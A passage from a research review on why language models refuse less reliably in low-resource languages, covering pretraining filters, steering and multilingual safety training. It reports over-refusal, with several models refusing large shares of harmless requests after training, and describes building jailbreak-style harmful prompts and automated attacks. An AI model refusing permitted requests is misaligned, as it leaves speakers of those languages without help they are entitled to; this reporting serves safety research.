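| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering means adjusting the model's activations as it generates text. The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but also made every treatment work better. With much more than 10 to 15 percent 4chan text, toxicity after treatment began to rise again.

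The explanation Li and colleagues offer concerns how a model stores rare concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has numbers in an activation, so their directions overlap. For concepts with directions *v* of length 1, they define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other:

*ε*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

A model that has seen few Yoruba threats might store them in a direction that overlaps with ordinary Yoruba. Training it to refuse threats could then make it refuse harmless requests too, though nobody has tested this. To illustrate how overlap causes this, suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and slang has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Their overlap is 0.8, so pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from slang. The link between rarity and overlap is an analogy from a tiny test model with 12 patterns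 and four-number activations. In that model, a pattern that was rare in training was more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples.

The advantage is smaller than the last row of the table suggests, because strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained with 4chan text. When steering worsened both models' predictions by about the same amount, the 4chan model scored 8.19 on ToxiGen and the clean model 19.82, but on a second set of prompts they scored 14.28 and 13.33. On 200 harmful prompts, strong steering reduced the success rate of automated attacks to 38.5 percent for the 4chan model and 46 percent for the clean model, a difference that could be due to chance.

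Whether deleting text helps seems to depend on what a developer wants to prevent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats durably removed that knowledge. It also reports that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained with it. Developers can also add text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents to pretraining improved a model's alignment and complemented later training, without obviously requiring developers to filter the rest of the data.

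Toxicity filters also remove text that is not toxic. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on English web pages. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged sentences they judged, although the sample deliberately favored cases on which automated systems disagreed. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the C4 block list caught 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found that the same list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Quality filters removed 11 to 45 percent, depending on the filter and the group, and they removed more mentions of men than of women. Neither study trained a model on the filtered text.

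Li and colleagues tested only in English, and no published experiment appears to compare refusals in another language with and without toxic-text filtering. The closest multilingual case is *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open Swiss models. Its developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish, and deleted the highest-scoring 5 percent of documents in each. This rule deletes the same share of a corpus regardless of how much of it is toxic.

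The Apertus developers applied no quality or toxicity filters of their own outside the 20 largest languages. They randomly sampled text in the remaining languages, keeping one third at first and one tenth in the last stages, to match the share their quality filter kept in the larger languages. Smaller languages therefore lost text at the same rate as large ones, but the loss did not depend on the text's style or subject.

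The larger Apertus model did about equally well in all 12 languages of a safety test. Its average scores across five kinds of harm ranged from 46.6 in Bengali to 48.9 in Thai, with English at 48.8 (lower is safer). Only English and Chinese, of the 12, had toxicity filters, and their scores did not stand out. But the test includes no language as low-resource as Yoruba, and the developers trained no unfiltered model for comparison. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the smaller Apertus model gave unsafe help with more than a quarter of harmful requests in Yoruba and Amharic. Neither language had a toxicity filter, so filtering in those languages can't be the reason.

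### Why fewer refusals in smaller languages don't implicate pruning

Languages with little web text differ from English in many other ways, several of which could lower refusal rates even without deduplication or pruning.

| Factor | How it could weaken refusals |
|---|---|
| Tokenization | The tokenizer splits a dangerous word into fragments that the model rarely saw together. |
| Script | A language that shares few tokens with English gains less from English safety training. |
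| Distance from English | Different vocabulary and grammar make it harder for the model to apply English lessons. |
| Translation quality | A garbled test prompt hides the harm, or garbled safety examples teach the model little. |
| Safety data | Developers collect fewer examples in languages with fewer users and annotators. |
| Range of subjects | Bible and Wikipedia text contains little everyday language about drugs, fraud or threats. |

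These factors tend to occur together, so comparing one or two dozen languages can't reliably separate them. The nine languages that Balani and Panda tested were also too few.

The same ranking can support opposing explanations. Faruna argued that the order of refusal rates in the four West African languages is consistent with refusals depending on how much safety data a language has, but we would expect the same order if they depended on the amount of pretraining text. Faruna measured neither amount. Aziz and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl as a proxy because developers usually don't publish their pretraining mixtures, but that share describes the web before any developer has pruned it.

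Comparing closely related languages is a rough way to check whether the amount of text explains the safety gap. Galician, Swiss German and Bosnian all have much less text online than the larger relatives listed beside them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe help in Neuwinger and colleagues' results from before their safety training, with the larger language first.

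| Languages | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese / Galician | 10.1 / 11.7 | 21.2 / 14.6 | 16.7 / 14.0 |
| German / Swiss German | 7.4 / 8.9 | 13.2 / 13.0 | 10.6 / 12.1 |
| Croatian / Bosnian | 11.3 / 10.1 | 32.3 / 31.0 | 21.8 / 20.1 |

Models are about as safe in the smaller language as in its larger relative in nearly every case, and sometimes safer. A model can evidently apply what it learned from a large language to a close relative, which would also soften the effect of any pruning. Yoruba and Amharic have no relative with nearly as much text as German. The amount of text doesn't predict the rate of unsafe help well among unrelated languages either. Llama gave unsafe help to 30.7 percent of requests in Korean and 8.7 percent in Hausa. Llama's weak Hausa may explain part of that difference, since an incoherent answer counts as safe.

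Even a perfect correlation between surviving text and refusals would say little about pruning. The amount of text a developer trains on is

*D* = *A* × *k*

where *A* is the amount available on the web and *k* is the fraction kept. In the crawl described earlier, English has about 48,000 times as many pages as Yoruba. The cleaning in DCAD-2000 kept 93 percent of English documents and 91 percent of Yoruba ones. Applied to that crawl, those rates would raise the ratio to about 49,000. If a much harsher filter kept half of the English pages and a tenth of the Yoruba pages, the ratio would rise to 240,000, and most of the difference would still come from the web itself.

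Pruning could still matter within a language. Deleting the few Yoruba pages that use a slang word for a drug would hardly change Yoruba's share of the data, so a comparison across languages would miss any effect.

Comparing models from developers who prune the same language differently would be more informative, but few developers publish the records this would require. The reports for ten of the models surveyed by Stranisci and Hardmeier do not mention filtering harmful text. The developers being compared would also use different tokenizers and safety data, so several explanations would remain possible even with complete records.

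## What narrows the gap?

Developers can try to narrow the safety gap without knowing exactly what causes it. Before pretraining, they can keep more of the text in a small language or add some. After pretraining, they can improve the model's safety training. Nearly all measurements of safety in small languages concern the second approach.

### Adding knowledge before pretraining

Rehydration and class quotas change how much of the existing text a model trains on. A developer can also judge pages more accurately, or make new ones.

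A quality classifier needs labeled examples, which few small languages have. Developers can instead train the classifier on English examples and apply it to other languages through a multilingual embedding model. But if the embedding model represents Yoruba poorly, the classifier's scores for Yoruba pages will be close to arbitrary. The finding that 15 percent of the tokens can be enough comes from languages such as German and Chinese, where developers have text to spare. In a small language, a better classifier mainly helps by rejecting fewer good pages.

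Making new text usually means translating English pages or having a model write in the target language. For facts that English pages already state, translation should be far more efficient than cross-lingual transfer. At the rates that Gaber and colleagues measured, 60 English exposures are equivalent to between 0.5 and 4 exposures in another language. The small model that Lu and Zhang tested needed more than that to learn a fact. Sixty accurate translations would provide up to 60 exposures, and the model would also see the fact's names and vocabulary in the target language.

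Translation can't supply a fact that no English page states, such as which products sold in Hausa-speaking areas are toxic. It is also a poor source of slang and of the threats people actually make. A model that writes original Hausa text is similarly limited to the local facts it has learned, and it may invent others. Translation and generation are both likely to be worst in the languages that most need text. Generated text may also be repetitive, like the bot-written articles in Cebuano Wikipedia. If a filter has deleted the only page on a local danger, restoring that page would help more than adding thousands of translations on other subjects.

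### Building safety examples from templates

To build their multilingual safety data, Neuwinger and colleagues started with 2,500 harmful English prompts, most of them written to get around a model's safeguards, and processed each one as follows:

1. A language model replaces the harmful words with labeled slots, such as "illicit substance", translates the remaining template and writes two paraphrases.
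2. It fills the slots with harmful words in the target language, up to five times for each wording. One English prompt can therefore produce 15 harmful prompts in each language.
3. It fills the same slots with harmless words, producing requests that resemble the harmful ones but are safe to answer.
4. Where possible, it also makes a local version, using groups, organizations or events from a list compiled for that language.

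A second model checked the work at each stage, accepting nearly all the translated templates but rejecting about half of the harmless versions. Only 28 percent of the templates suited a local name. The process produced 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The researchers reserved all versions of 500 original prompts for testing and built a separate test in 60 languages from 200 other harmful requests.

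Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers made 600 judgments in 11 of the languages. They rated the prompts about 4.4 out of 5 for both naturalness and cultural fit. They agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. Some refusals that count as wrongful in this test may therefore be reasonable.

The local versions revealed failures that the translations did not. One German template was a request for a message urging a group to join in harassment. Olmo 3 7B refused all five generic versions, including one about football fans and a referee, but complied when the request named a real far-right movement and used that movement's term for naturalized citizens. After the new training, the model refused that request too.

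Local names lowered the rate of unsafe help in most of the leading models tested. But with the wording fixed, models often gave unsafe help on only the generic or only the local version of a request. When at least one version got unsafe help, both did in only 40 to 45 percent of cases.

The lists of local names also depend on pretraining, because a language model generated them from what it learned there. A second model checked the lists, but people reviewed only those for a few languages that the researchers knew, and Zulu had no list. If pruning removes the pages that mention a local extremist group, a model may be unable to name that group when a developer later asks it for safety examples.

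The researchers then trained several models in two stages. They fine-tuned each model on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then used DPO on answers the model had generated itself. The table shows rates before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO, averaged over the 60 languages.

| Model | Harmful requests given unsafe help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4% | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3% |
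| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3% | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0% | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9% | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8% |

Both Apertus models ended up safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Llama's rate of wrongful refusals rose slightly, and Olmo's rose to seven times its earlier level. On a separate English test, however, Llama's rate rose from 4.6 to 24.8 percent, though the researchers judged about a fifth of that test's supposedly harmless prompts to be harmful.

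The training also made the models worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0 to 68.5 percent and the older Apertus model's from 63.3 to 51.4 percent. The researchers suggest that the general instruction data was not good enough and that the fine-tuning changed the models too aggressively.

### Copying a model's own English behavior

A model that refuses reliably in English already has the behavior it needs in Swahili. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used this to train models without buying or writing any example answers. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". In self-distillation, both are copies of the same model, and here the teacher has more information:

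1. The student receives a harmful request in one language, such as Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the same request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. One of the two writes an answer. In the version described here, the student does.
4. At every token, the software compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and adjusts the student to be more like the teacher. The teacher doesn't change.

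Most tokens in a refusal have little to do with safety, so the researchers gave more weight to tokens on which the teacher is sure and the student disagrees:

weight = (1 − *H*/log *K*) × (1 − *p*)

*H* is the entropy over the teacher's *K* most likely next tokens, which is low when the teacher gives one of them most of the probability, and *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's most likely token. The researchers set *K* to 32. If the first factor is 0.9, the weight is 0.72 when *p* is 0.2 and 0.045 when *p* is 0.95. The software then rescales the weights to average 1 over the answer.

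The researchers trained four models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them on the 315 harmful prompts that Deng and colleagues had collected in ten languages. The table shows failure rates before and after training. An answer counts as a failure if it is unsafe, meaningless or irrelevant.

| Model | Bengali (in training) | Swahili (not in training) | Javanese (not in training) |
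|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5 → 5.7% | 32.1 → 3.2% | 9.5 → 1.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.0 → 2.2% | 69.5 → 4.1% | 39.4 → 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.9 → 5.4% | 99.1 → 33.3% | 15.6 → 3.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.2 → 3.8% | 94.9 → 67.6% | 19.7 → 16.8% |

The Llama models improved about as much in Swahili and Javanese as in Bengali, even though the researchers added no text in the first two languages. Much of the original gap in those models must therefore have come from something other than missing text. Qwen3 still failed on two thirds of the Swahili prompts.

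Both pieces of the teacher's extra information helped. Llama 3's average failure rate over the ten languages fell from 21.2 to 2.0 percent when the teacher had both the English request and the instruction to reason in English. It fell to 7.0 percent with only the request and to 8.0 percent with only the instruction. When the researchers instead gave the teacher a ready-made refusal, the rate fell only to 11.6 percent, and the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test dropped from 48.2 to 18.6, they suspect because the student had learned a shortcut. With the full method, the knowledge score stayed at 48.2.

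Self-distillation is cheap because it doesn't require paying GPT-4o to write the answers, which Qin and colleagues estimate would have cost $650 for ordinary fine-tuning and $1,200 for methods that need a better and a worse answer to each request. Their method still needs well-translated requests. One pass over the data took 2.1 hours for Llama 3 on a single graphics processor, twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

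The safety results don't include a rate of wrongful refusals, which is a serious omission. The training requests came from a safety dataset, and a model could learn from them to refuse anything that sounds sensitive. The knowledge and mathematics tests wouldn't reveal this, because they contain few questions that resemble harmful requests. Speakers of the smaller languages didn't check the safety results either. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the people who checked a 3 percent sample of its judgments read machine translations into English.

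### Why safety data needs harmless requests

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence on what causes wrongful refusals. It studies Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, using SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B that was adapted to Southeast Asian languages but had no explicit safety training.

The researchers collected harmless and toxic posts from a Singaporean forum and local sections of Reddit, and turned them into prompts using conversational templates. For the unsafe prompts, GPT-4o wrote refusals using a list of harmful Singlish terms, and the researchers kept SEA-Lion's original answers as bad examples. For the safe prompts, they kept SEA-Lion's answers as good examples. They trained each model on 25,000 examples and tested it on 12,500 safe and 12,500 unsafe prompts.

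One study compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization). DPO needs pairs of answers, while KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. The safe prompts had one answer each, so KTO could learn from them but DPO could not.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
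| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO without safe prompts | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The model trained with DPO alone refused more than two thirds of the safe prompts. In its training data, refusing was always the better answer, so the training did not reward distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. Removing the safe prompts from KTO's training data caused the same problem, raising wrongful refusals from 1.0 to 30.6 percent while hardly changing toxicity.

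Neuwinger and colleagues also used DPO, and it reduced wrongful refusals, so DPO need not increase them. Of the 58,272 pairs of answers on which they trained Apertus, 53,184 concerned harmless requests. A developer who translates only harmful prompts into Yoruba could therefore produce a model that looks very safe but is of little use to Yoruba speakers.

The paper's abstract reports a 99 percent reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5 to 8.7 percent is a reduction of 83 percent. Some of the remaining toxicity may be false positives, caused by refusals that repeated an offensive word. After fine-tuning and KTO, the model refused 99.6 percent of unsafe prompts, so at least 8.3 percent of its answers were counted as both refusals and toxic.

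Lim and colleagues tested their models only in Singlish and English. On an English test of statements about minority groups, the best-performing combination, fine-tuning and KTO, reduced toxic answers from 19.5 to 5.9 percent, so the training carried over to another kind of text. This result doesn't show what would happen in Swahili, because Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English and the model already knew English well. The source of the training examples is more relevant to small languages. The examples were forum posts, a kind of informal writing that quality filters tend to score poorly, and a developer who has discarded such posts has also discarded text that could be used for safety training.

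### Do the remedies reach languages with almost no text?

Neuwinger and colleagues report good average results in 16 untrained languages, but many of these, such as Galician and Bosnian, have a close relative in the training data, so the averages don't settle this. Hausa and Zulu are the only two from sub-Saharan Africa. The following averages for unsafe help after training, calculated from the published results for each language, separate these two from the rest.

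| Model | 43 trained languages other than English | 14 untrained languages | Hausa and Zulu (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 1.1% | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.8% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

All three models did worse in Hausa and Zulu, and Apertus did much worse. Scarce text may explain part of this, but not all of it. Welsh, Irish and Maltese also have little text online, yet Apertus gave unsafe help with less than 2 percent of requests in each.

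Training in the language itself reduces unsafe help further, but it can make the model refuse more harmless requests. The next table shows how often the models did this before and after both stages of training.

| Language | In training? | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 20.8 → 6.2% | 6.4 → 5.8% | 10.3 → 10.1% |
| Swahili | Yes | 7.1 → 10.5% | 5.8 → 5.6% | 0.3 → 45.1% |
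| Yoruba | Yes | 0.0 → 27.3% | 0.0 → 14.7% | 0.6 → 9.7% |
| Amharic | Yes | 0.0 → 4.3% | 0.0 → 4.5% | 0.6 → 0.0% |
| Hausa | No | 3.8 → 0.0% | 10.4 → 7.7% | 1.2 → 13.7% |
| Zulu | No | 3.3 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.3 → 10.1% |

After the training, Apertus gave almost no unsafe help in Yoruba, but it refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests. Olmo gave almost no unsafe help in Swahili, but it refused nearly half of the harmless requests. These models may have become more likely to refuse any request that sounds dangerous, without learning to tell which ones are. Balani and Panda's results with harmless look-alikes would lead us to expect this.

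Some of these rates are uncertain because they are based on fewer than 30 answers. The disputed labels also inflate the rates, but they can't easily explain a rise on the same set of requests. In a smaller check on Apertus and Llama, most of the wrongful refusals that fine-tuning added were hedged or partial answers, which are less harmful to users than flat refusals.

Olmo may have done worst on harmless requests because its developers pretrained it mostly on English. Discarding nearly all text in other languages is an extreme form of pruning by language, so such a model might learn only a crude version of refusal in Swahili. Apertus had much more multilingual pretraining, and its average rate of wrongful refusals fell. This comparison supports the deletion hypothesis only weakly, because Llama's pretraining was also largely in English and its average hardly changed. The Apertus results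 in Yoruba also show that multilingual pretraining doesn't guarantee good judgment in every language it includes.

Qwen3's results in Swahili show more clearly that safety training can't fix incoherent or irrelevant answers. After self-distillation, only 6.7 percent of its answers were unsafe, but 61 percent were meaningless or irrelevant. In one example, the original model treated a question about prostituting an adult daughter as one about paying for her wedding. After training, its English reasoning identified the subject correctly and flagged the request as possibly illegal, but its Swahili answer was incoherent.

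In that example, safety training without any Swahili text repaired the model's ability to recognize harm but not its ability to write a refusal. Recalibration with a few examples has the same limitation. A model needs ordinary competence in a language both to write a usable refusal and to answer a harmless question. If pruning removes genuine Swahili text that the model needed to learn the language, later safety training may stop most of the unsafe help but still leave Swahili speakers with nonsense or unnecessary refusals.
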